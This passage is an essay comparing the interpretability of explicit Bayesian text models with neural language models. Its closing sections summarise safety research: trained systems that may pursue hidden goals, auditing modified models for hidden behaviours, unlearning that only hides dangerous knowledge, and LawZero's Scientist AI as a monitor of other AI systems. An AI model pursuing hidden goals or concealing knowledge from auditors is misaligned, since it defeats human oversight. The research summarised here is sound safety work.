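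Complexity also doesn't necessarily make a model unreadable. Nobody can compress an encyclopedia to a page, but any reader can look up an article and understand it. The theorem doesn't establish whether the contents of a large Bayesian model would be readable in this way or look like noise.

### Labels without guaranteed meanings

Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that probabilistic models look readable mainly because people have labelled them. In one well-known diagram, the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the pavement and make it slippery. The labels make this easy to follow, but the model would make the same predictions if they were random strings. With different labels, the same diagram could show the season affecting bedroom temperature and exercise, which both affect sleep and, through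 it, productivity.

Wentworth thinks interpreting a model means working out what its variables correspond to in the world. That task is the same for an unlabelled variable in a Bayesian model as for a neuron in a network. A variable labelled "tree" may not track trees reliably, and the label can hide the problem. Wentworth suggests we may be lucky that neural networks are ahead, because at least they don't look more understandable than they are.

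This applies to large hidden Markov models (HMMs), such as Chiu and Rush's, which has 32,768 unnamed states. Anyone who named the states would have to check that each behaved as its name implied.

1a3orn (2023), in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, attributes most of the difficulty of interpreting language models to their subject matter. An image model builds up from lines and curves to eyes and faces, but a model that predicts text well has to represent an enormous range of things, including some that no longer exist or never could. 1a3orn therefore predicts that any model matching a transformer's perplexity will be hard to interpret at first, whatever its design. So far only neural networks have reached that level, so nobody can yet test the prediction on a glass-box model. 1a3orn expects people to understand such models eventually, and compares the problem to the one Kepler faced in working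 out his laws from tables of planetary observations.

### Replies from the glass-box side

In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, a probabilistic programming researcher replies that people choose what a model's hypotheses can look like. If the hypotheses are programs built from familiar parts, a learned program will consist of those parts. The researcher adds that some large models, such as the Unity game engine and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz, stay readable. One person may not understand everything in them, but people can still read and improve the parts.

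People wrote those programs, however, and another commenter doubts that learned programs would be as clear. A program covering everything from the colour of tires to when a mathematician should try a certain inequality might be a billion times more complicated than existing examples, and nobody knows how to label all its parts automatically. The first researcher conceded in 2022 that automatic program writing was at an early stage. Language models have since become good at programming and can add names and comments as they write code. This makes the idea more plausible, but they make errors in probabilistic programs, so someone still has to check that the labels match the calculations.

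Another reply is that researchers know from the start which algorithm an explicit Bayesian model runs, even if it has a huge set of unlabelled variables. They would consider it major progress to discover that a neural network was running a known Bayesian algorithm on such a set. Restricting how a system is built can also make guarantees possible. Engineers usually find it much easier to prove that a program is secure if they wrote it for that purpose in a restricted language than if they have to analyse an arbitrary finished program. Likewise, Willems and colleagues could prove their loss bound for context tree weighting without reading any of the counts it would store, because they had chosen the calculation.

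A third commenter thinks Wentworth's title goes too far because a difference of degree can matter. If a probabilistic model needs 5 unlabelled parameters for a task and a neural network needs 5,000, the probabilistic model is clearly easier to understand. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, people may not understand either model. The large HMMs fall between these two cases. At five minutes per state, one person could describe all 32,768 states in about 16 months of full-time work, though the descriptions might not be accurate.

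### A Pitman–Yor model with 1.7 billion contexts

A large Pitman–Yor model is a useful test of these arguments. It predicts each word by blending counts from longer and shorter contexts. Trained on the One Billion Word Benchmark, the version with unlimited context would store up to 1.7 billion contexts. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for a readable model. Its concepts must have the meanings its reader gives them, its output must depend only on those concepts, and it must combine them in ways the reader can follow.

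The Pitman–Yor model meets the condition about meanings. The context "bank was" stands for those two words in that order, and the program uses them to look up the counts. Swapping the labels of two contexts would change the predictions, unlike swapping labels in the sprinkler diagram, so Wentworth's objection is weak here. The predictions depend only on the counts, the seating plans inferred from them, and a few parameters with stated roles.

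A reader can follow the combinations behind a single prediction more easily than the whole model. A 4-gram version uses four sets of counts for each prediction, however much text it was trained on, so a person can check the arithmetic in a few minutes. But reading 1.7 billion contexts at one per second would take 54 years without a break. Barbiero and colleagues give the similar example of a rule with a thousand conditions, which is well defined but too long for anyone to take in.

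A program could search the whole model on a reader's behalf, for example by listing every context that gives "steep" a probability above 0.1, so the model is like an enormous index. Wyeth is right that a short formula produces more than anyone can read, but the entries in this model keep their meanings.

The example doesn't refute 1a3orn, because the model predicts too poorly. On this benchmark, it would probably have done worse than the best neural systems of 2013. Using sequences of actual words as contexts makes the model readable but also weakens it, because it has no variable that "bank" and "embankment" could share. Learned variables could connect them, but they would have no labels, so Wentworth's objection would apply again. Nobody has built a model that learns such variables, keeps their meanings clear and predicts as well as a large network.

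### Building concepts into a language model

Some researchers have made neural networks more readable by changing how they train them. The company Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that nothing in ordinary training makes a network organise its calculations around human concepts, so explanations added afterwards are unreliable.

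They first collected hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, such as sports or gradient descent. They then trained a program to label passages with these concepts and ran it on more than a trillion tokens. Steerling learned to predict both the concepts and the text.

The concepts enter the calculation just before the output. Steerling gives each possible token y a score, which is the sum

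score of y = contributions of the individual concepts + residual.

The residual is the part of the score that no concept accounts for. Suppose "steep" has a score of 2.0, made up of 1.8 from a concept about rivers, −0.4 from one about banking and a residual of 0.6. Removing the river concept lowers the score to 0.2. Because probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, this reduces the weight of "steep" to e^−1.8, or about 17%, of its previous value before the model rescales the probabilities. The contributions add up exactly to the score, and a user can strengthen or weaken a concept without retraining the model.

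Steerling can also show which parts of the input affected an answer. It is a diffusion model trained to restore hidden tokens, so a user can hide a word and measure how the answer changes without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. For any output, Steerling can also find similar passages in its training data, although Madsen and colleagues don't claim that those passages caused the output.

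To measure how much the concept layer affects performance, they trained diffusion models and ordinary next-token models with and without it, across a thousandfold range of computation. The layer reduced performance by about the same small amount at every scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied more on them and less on the residual. The concept layer makes up 4% of Steerling's parameters and would make up less than 1% of the parameters in a much larger model.

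Steerling's average score on standard benchmarks is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Because the amount of computation differs too, this comparison can't isolate how much the concepts lower the score. The matched experiments are better evidence, though they don't extend to the size of the leading models. Barbiero and colleagues similarly report that language models built to satisfy their conditions match equivalent opaque ones, and they conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and readability is an artefact of design.

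Steerling remains mostly a black box. A transformer with the other 96% of the parameters decides which concepts apply, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim people can understand all of it. The labels can also be incomplete. A variable labelled "sports" might carry hidden information about gender even though the breakdown correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the variable. Still, a user can see which named ideas raised or lowered the probability of a word, which the states of a large HMM don't show.

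### Transformers written without training

A more radical approach avoids training altogether. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (November 2026), Mehta, Singh and colleagues had AI agents write the parameters of small transformers directly in code, without any automatic fitting to data. The agents tested each version, revised it and explained their changes.

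On 13 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, all 26 runs with Claude Opus 5.5 gave the correct answer on every one of 2,000 new examples. The agents mostly implemented known algorithms. For the greatest common divisor, they repeatedly replaced a pair of numbers (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)). Starting from 12 and 8, this gives (4, 8), (4, 4), (0, 4) and (4, 0), so the answer is 4. The network carries out each step with three simple units. The smallest perfect networks had a median of 166 parameters.

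Language was much harder. The agents tried four classification tasks and produced networks with about 190,000 parameters. These scored well above a simple baseline on three tasks but did not beat it at recognising paraphrases. The best network for judging whether a review is positive uses 1,515 hand-written word patterns. It reverses positive evidence that follows a word such as "not", then adds up all the evidence. A reader can easily understand this method and think of sentences it would misjudge. The agents did not attempt to predict the next word.

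To test readability, Mehta and colleagues had a language model describe each network in at most 200 words, then gave a new session of the same model only the description and the task. It rebuilt all the algorithmic networks with perfect accuracy. The rebuilt language networks lost 1.4 percentage points on average, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the originals', compared with 0.51 for networks rebuilt without a description.

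The best text compressors would encode 200 words in only about a thousand bits. The new session had to supply the rest from its own knowledge, for example about which words are positive. So a short description can explain a complex model to a reader who already knows a lot about the subject. This is another reason Legg's theorem doesn't rule out readable predictors, since his measure of complexity assumes no prior knowledge of language. But the reader in this test was a language model, so the test doesn't show that people could have rebuilt the networks.

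### Reading single neurons

Other researchers argue that ordinary networks are easier to read than most of the field believed. In the current design, each neuron in a transformer calculates one number from its input, multiplies it by a fixed vector, and adds the result to the information that later layers use. Earlier researchers found many neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, and concluded that networks use each neuron to represent several concepts.

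*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, challenged this conclusion. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, examined neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B and counted positive and negative activations separately. By this count, about 90% had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it used an older model and weaker tools.

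Many apparent mixtures turned out to combine related things. One neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" later detected "diy", and then "do it yourself". In a famous early example, a neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job.

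Two other papers support parts of the argument. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reports that researchers can explain a model's calculations about as compactly with its neurons as with features extracted by an additional network. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron, for instance, adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of a Gospel, so its contribution is the same even though the contexts have little in common.

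*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested written descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, so the paper also tested removing neurons and replacing them with activations predicted from the descriptions. The predicted activations repaired 73% of the damage that any replacement could have repaired.

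Such tests matter because a convincing explanation can be worthless. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that common methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Descriptions that predict a neuron's behaviour come closer to what Wentworth wants than names a modeller gives to variables. Researchers could test descriptions of an HMM's hidden states in the same way.

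Even with an accurate description of every neuron, a person might be unable to follow a single prediction. Tigges and colleagues found that setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero increased loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same increase in loss in 23 open models and counted the neurons each model needed per token. In four families, larger models needed more neurons per token, but a smaller share of their total.

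| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Reading the descriptions of the neurons behind a single prediction by the largest Gemma model would take 79 hours at one neuron per second. Tracing a prediction by the 4-gram Pitman–Yor model still requires only four sets of counts. Its advantage in tracing single predictions therefore grows as models get larger, even if each neuron is as easy to describe as a context.

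Researchers can know the main job of most neurons without knowing how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer. This may explain why experts give such different estimates of how much they understand. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before.

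### Would readability bring safety?

Wyeth doubts that a learning program would be safe just because it is short and elegant. Safety depends on what the system tries to achieve, and simple code may not reveal this. A transformer's initial training already has a simple goal, to minimise log loss, but the trained system could develop internal processes that pursue other goals. Wyeth suspects that the simplest programs capable of becoming intelligent would have this problem too. Wyeth still expects a deeper understanding of intelligence to help, because designers could use it to choose a safer goal.

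Commenters on the essay disagree about how much it would help to understand a system. One argues that understanding can prevent particular failures. For example, strict limits on a system's probabilities could stop it from obeying anyone who promises an absurdly large reward. But safety requires preventing every serious failure, and the same commenter warns that understanding a system often "just means you know how the AI will kill you". Another points out that even a simple system can behave unpredictably, and that researchers who understand a system well can also make it more powerful.

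The work on neurons gives some evidence of practical benefits. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than using classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. In another test, most methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model appeared only to hide it, and the neurons helped show how.

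These tests check for problems that researchers already had in mind. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that explanations must predict what a model will do in new situations, and should do so better than a person who only reads the prompt. It proposes tests with gibberish, prompts designed to bypass safeguards, and random patterns that a model must learn on the spot.

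A Pitman–Yor model would do well on the gibberish test, because a person could work out in advance that it would fall back on shorter contexts. It is predictable because its formula stays fixed while the counts change. A more capable glass-box system might rewrite its own methods as it learned, as Wyeth expects, and its designers could then no longer rely on the original formula to predict its behaviour.

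## What would have to change for glass-box methods to win

Explicit models of English have so far been either too simple or too slow. Faster inference would help the rich but slow ones, and AI systems might write better models than people have had time to. Researchers could also extract readable rules from a network that already predicts well, or judge predictors by something other than log loss.

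### Faster inference on graphics processors

Much of approximate Bayesian inference is guessing and checking. In importance sampling, a program draws many possible explanations of the data, weights each by how well it fits, and averages their predictions. The weights also correct for any bias in how the program guesses. The guesses don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor (GPU) can test thousands at once.

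*Probabilistic Programming with Vectorized Programmable Inference* (Becker, Huot and colleagues, 2026) presents GenJAX, a programming language in which a programmer writes the code for one guess and a single command converts it into code for many. In a test that fitted a curve to noisy points, the running time stayed almost constant as the number of guesses grew, until the GPU ran out of memory. GenJAX is nearly as fast as code that experts have optimised by hand. In one case study, a GenJAX program found an earlier state of a 512 × 512 board in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. In another, a program located a robot from simulated laser measurements. Both programs ran in milliseconds on consumer GPUs.

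Finding a program that explains a text requires a much larger search. In the simplified version of Yang and Piantadosi's prior, each building block of a program takes 4 bits, so the 11-block program for aⁿbⁿ has a probability of 2^−44. A GPU that tested a billion random programs a second would need about five hours to find it, and about 10 billion years to find a program twice as long.

Sequential Monte Carlo shortens such searches by checking partial guesses. Suppose a text has ten sentences, each with 32 equally likely interpretations, of which only one fits. A search that guesses all ten at once will succeed about once in 10^15 tries. Sequential Monte Carlo instead makes 1,000 guesses about the first sentence, keeps the 31 or so that fit, copies them until it has 1,000 again, and moves on to the next sentence. It needs about 10,000 guesses in total. But if only the last sentence shows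 which kind of "bank" a story is about, the search may already have discarded the right interpretation. Searches for programs have a similar problem, because half a program often predicts nothing useful.

The Probabilistic Computation Project at Japan's National Institute of Informatics calls its plan for larger probabilistic programs "scaling AI the human way". The plan builds on software from MIT's Probabilistic Computing Project, led by Vikash Mansinghka, who co-wrote the GenJAX paper. In a 2022 talk, *Scaling Inference Mission*, Mansinghka described faster inference for symbolic models of the world as a bet that could support MIT's other research on intelligence.

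The Japanese project credits the MIT software with leading results in several fields, achieved with about one-twentieth as many lines of code as experts' handwritten programs. In perception, a probabilistic program can model the scene itself, including the positions of objects. In the language application that Becker and colleagues list, a probabilistic program controls a large language model while it generates text, but the neural network still supplies the word probabilities. Neither application is evidence that a probabilistic program can predict text on its own.

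According to the Japanese project, special hardware from MIT can make probabilistic programs 100 to 10,000 times more power-efficient. Even a 10,000-fold gain in speed would only cut the search for the 22-block program from 10 billion years to about a million. The same gain in power efficiency would let a hidden Markov model with a full transition table have 100 times as many states for the same power, which would add 6.6 bits to its memory. A better way of guessing programs would help far more. If a neural network proposed the right 22-block program once in a million tries, the GPU would find it in a fraction of a second.

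### Training a network to write statistical programs

The pseudonymous writer Gwern proposes a way to train such a network in *Symbolic PFNs (SPFNs)*. The network would read a dataset and write a program in Stan, a language for Bayesian models, that could have generated the data.

Real datasets would make poor training examples, because many are unavailable and the published models often fit them badly. But anyone can run a Stan program forwards, drawing its unknown quantities from their priors and then drawing data from the result. The program describes these simulated data perfectly. Repeating this for thousands of programs gives an unlimited supply of datasets paired with the correct program, and the network learns to recover the program from the data. If M is a program and D a dataset, the network should learn to write M with probability proportional to

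P(D | M) × P(M),

where P(M) is the program's share of the training collection and P(D | M) averages over its unknown quantities.

For example, suppose the data record whether each of ten documents contains the word "bank", and all ten do. Three quarters of the training programs assume that each document has a 1/2 chance of containing the word, which gives these data a probability of 1/1,024. The rest treat the chance as unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, which gives the data a probability of 1/11. Given these data, a well-trained network would write the second kind of program 97% of the time.

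A user could then read the program, test it on new data and reject it if it predicted badly. This would be a stronger check than asking a language model to explain its own prediction, since the explanation may be unrelated to how the model made it. Gwern expects that a few passes through the network could replace calculations that now take weeks. The proposal also includes training the network on real data by fitting its suggestions with standard methods and adding the successful ones to its training set. Gwern warns that the network might then keep proposing similar models or fit the real data too closely.

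Gwern has not reported any results, and the idea would be hard to apply to text. People mostly write Stan programs for tables of measurements. Stan doesn't allow discrete unknowns, such as a word's grammatical state, so modellers have to write out the sum over their possible values by hand. The network would also have to infer a model of English from only the text that fits in its input.

AI agents can already search for explicit laws in other fields. ARIA's *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026) describes Albert, an agent that investigates hidden laws by experiment. One part proposes several hypotheses, some riskier than others, with an experiment for each, and another chooses which to test next. In the closest work on text, by Mehta and colleagues, agents wrote transparent classifiers but did not attempt next-word prediction.

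The Large Text Compression Benchmark gives a rough idea of how much agents would have to write. Its best count-based program, durilca'kingsize, needs 22.4 million more bytes for enwik9 than the transformer tufazip. If agents added readable rules to the counting program, and each rule saved 100 bytes more than it took to store, they would need 224,000 rules to catch up, assuming the savings didn't overlap. Reading those rules at one minute each would take a person about two years of full-time work.

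### Translating a trained network into rules

Researchers could start from a network that already predicts well and look for rules that make the same predictions, rather than search for rules from scratch. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) tried this with rules based on counts from the training text. For each of the last few tokens, a rule either requires an exact match, accepts any token, or leaves the position out. After "the old bank was", one rule might look up what followed "old bank was" in the training text, while another might look up what followed "old", any word, then "was". With up to seven tokens of context, there are 378 rules.

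Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on TinyStories and tested it on 100 new stories. For each token, Nguyen chose the rule whose probabilities came closest to the transformer's, then checked whether the rule and the transformer had the same most probable token.

| Rules | 1 token of context | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rules, best one chosen afterwards | 30.0% | 54.3% | 68.8% | 78.0% |
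| Exact endings only, best one chosen afterwards | 30.0% | 52.2% | 61.5% | 65.6% |
| Longest exact ending, fixed in advance | 30.0% | 48.7% | 54.6% | 56.7% |

A different measure of closeness raised the best figure to 79%. On Wikipedia, with a larger transformer, the agreement was 68%.

These rules can't replace the transformer, because Nguyen needed its answer to choose between them. Suppose three rules predict "closed", "not" and "full" after "the old bank was". If the transformer predicts "not", the second rule looks like a good description of it, but the rules alone didn't show which one to use. The lower two rows of the table use the same exact endings and differ only in how the ending is chosen, so seeing the transformer's answer adds 8.9 percentage points even with these few options.

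A Bayesian mixture of 378 equally weighted rules loses at most log₂ 378, or 8.6 bits, over a whole text compared with the best single rule, because that is the most information needed to identify the rule. If the best rule changes at every token, the bound rises to 8.6 bits per token, while the transformer's entire loss is only about 1.6 bits per token. A working translation into readable rules would therefore need a readable method for choosing the rule from the context alone. If another neural network made the choice, the method would again be a black box.

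Matching the top token is also an easier test than matching all the probabilities. Many rules give zero probability to tokens that the transformer gives some probability, so their log loss could be infinite. Nguyen says the rules describe the transformer's predictions rather than explain them, and thinks today's best language models go well beyond such rules. But the study suggests that translation might work where predictions don't depend much on the order of the training data. When five transformers trained on the same stories in different orders made similar predictions, a simple rule usually came close to them, even in rare contexts.

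*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) later reported an even closer fit with fewer variables. A word's frequency, its n-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the context explained up to 98% of the variation in the log probabilities that language models gave to words. The study covered more than 1,400 saved versions of models with up to 12 billion parameters.

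The unexplained 2% of the variance can still matter a great deal. If the log probabilities vary from word to word with a standard deviation of 5 bits, the unexplained part has a standard deviation of 5 × √0.02, or about 0.7 bits. For comparison, the best averaged model in the original One Billion Word Benchmark beat the Kneser–Ney 5-gram by about 0.6 bits per word. Michaelov and colleagues fitted their formula to probabilities the models had already produced, and only for the words that appeared in the text. The formula doesn't provide a complete set of next-word probabilities, and it measures similarity with word vectors whose numbers have no stated meanings.

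### Judging predictors by a different test

Calibration alone does not show that a model predicts text well. A predictor is calibrated if the events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. A table that always gives each word its overall frequency is calibrated, even though it does not use the context. Bayesian models represent their uncertainty explicitly, but they can still be badly calibrated if their hypotheses are wrong.

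Another test is whether a predictor's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose it gives a 70% probability that a news source is careful, and a 90% probability that a report from that source is true if the source is careful and 40% if not. The report's probability should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. If the predictor's direct estimate is 0.80, the two differ by 0.29 in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds.

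In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven language models for these probabilities in separate conversations. The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, both less than two percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

An explicit Bayesian model has no gap between its overall probability and the one its parts imply, because it calculates the overall probability from the parts. This is a small advantage over the best language models, and it disappears if the evidence is in ordinary words. Some of Potash's questions say only that "most sources are careful", and an explicit model can't use this until someone turns it into a number. Potash's test also gives users of language models a new way to identify doubtful answers without knowing the truth, because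 larger gaps tended to go with less accurate answers within every model.

Glass-box methods have a stronger case when the buyer needs a guarantee. Suppose a factory has to predict a million on-or-off signals from a machine, and its safety inspector requires a limit on the total loss and a traceable reason for every prediction. Context tree weighting already meets both requirements. Unlike any transformer, it guarantees that its code will be less than 7,984 bits (0.008 bits per signal) longer than that of the best tree of 1,000 contexts, even if an unforeseen fault changes the signals.

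The counting method may even predict better here. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) reports that transformers do worse than count-based methods on artificial languages in which the next symbol's probabilities are arbitrary and depend only on the last few symbols. Transformers can use evidence from similar contexts, but this doesn't help when similar contexts have unrelated probabilities.

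The same requirements would not make a glass-box method the best choice for suggesting replies to customers' emails. Customers describe the same problem in many different ways, so generalising across similar words matters much more. On Wikipedia text, even durilca'kingsize needs 21% more bits than tufazip. A company would have to value traceable suggestions enough to accept a loss of accuracy that large. If the law required reasons for a decision about a customer, a hybrid that used a language model only to read the email would probably be more practical than a Bayesian model of English.

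### Scientist AI

The most prominent current project with Bayesian aims relies on neural networks. Yoshua Bengio, who led the work on the 2003 neural language model, launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to make honest predictions without pursuing its own goals.

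Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define its target as the Bayesian posterior

P(statement | context, training records).

The statements are ordinary sentences that are either true or false, such as "the bank will reopen within a month". Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly for so many statements, so a neural network called the Predictor learns to approximate it. This is amortised inference, as with the transformers trained on coin tosses, but here nobody has the exact answer to compare against. The training objective must reach its minimum only when every answer equals the posterior, but Bengio and colleagues leave a full design for later.

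The training records must distinguish facts from claims. If a website contains the claim that the Earth is flat, the record states only that the claim appeared there. Whether the claim is true is a latent variable, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability from all the evidence. This is meant to stop the system from simply imitating what people write, so next-word prediction is not the system's main purpose. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for converting text into such records but no finished method.

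The Predictor can answer a question directly or with the help of a second learned model, the Explainer, which suggests relevant latent statements. For the bank, the Explainer might suggest that it closed for repairs or that it ran out of money. If the Predictor gives these explanations probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the chances of reopening within a month are 0.9 and 0.1 respectively, the combined answer is 0.58. A user can read and dispute each of the four numbers. Training penalises the Predictor when its direct answer disagrees with the combined one. Potash designed the consistency test with this system in mind.

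Scientist AI would therefore be only partly readable. Its explanations are ordinary sentences with stated probabilities, but the network that assigns the probabilities is a black box. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this network could contain beliefs that never appear in an explanation. Because most text consists of unverified claims, the Predictor may also see too few verified facts to learn what it means for a statement to be true. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer must always include the truth of a claim among its suggestions, which gives the Predictor practice at judging it. They regard it as an empirical question whether this works in fields with few verified facts.

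The main result of 2026 is a theorem about safety. It groups all possible Predictors by their training loss and limits the chance that training produces a dangerous one to

C × R.

R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply this fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small, because serious harm would require coordinated errors across many answers and because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. They have not measured either number. The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

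LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the system as a way to monitor other AI systems and block harmful actions. It says that experiments to test the theorem's assumptions are still only proposals. The finished Predictor is supposed to be trained without starting from an existing language model. For an earlier test, Bengio and colleagues suggest further training an existing model with their objective and labelled records, then measuring whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately.
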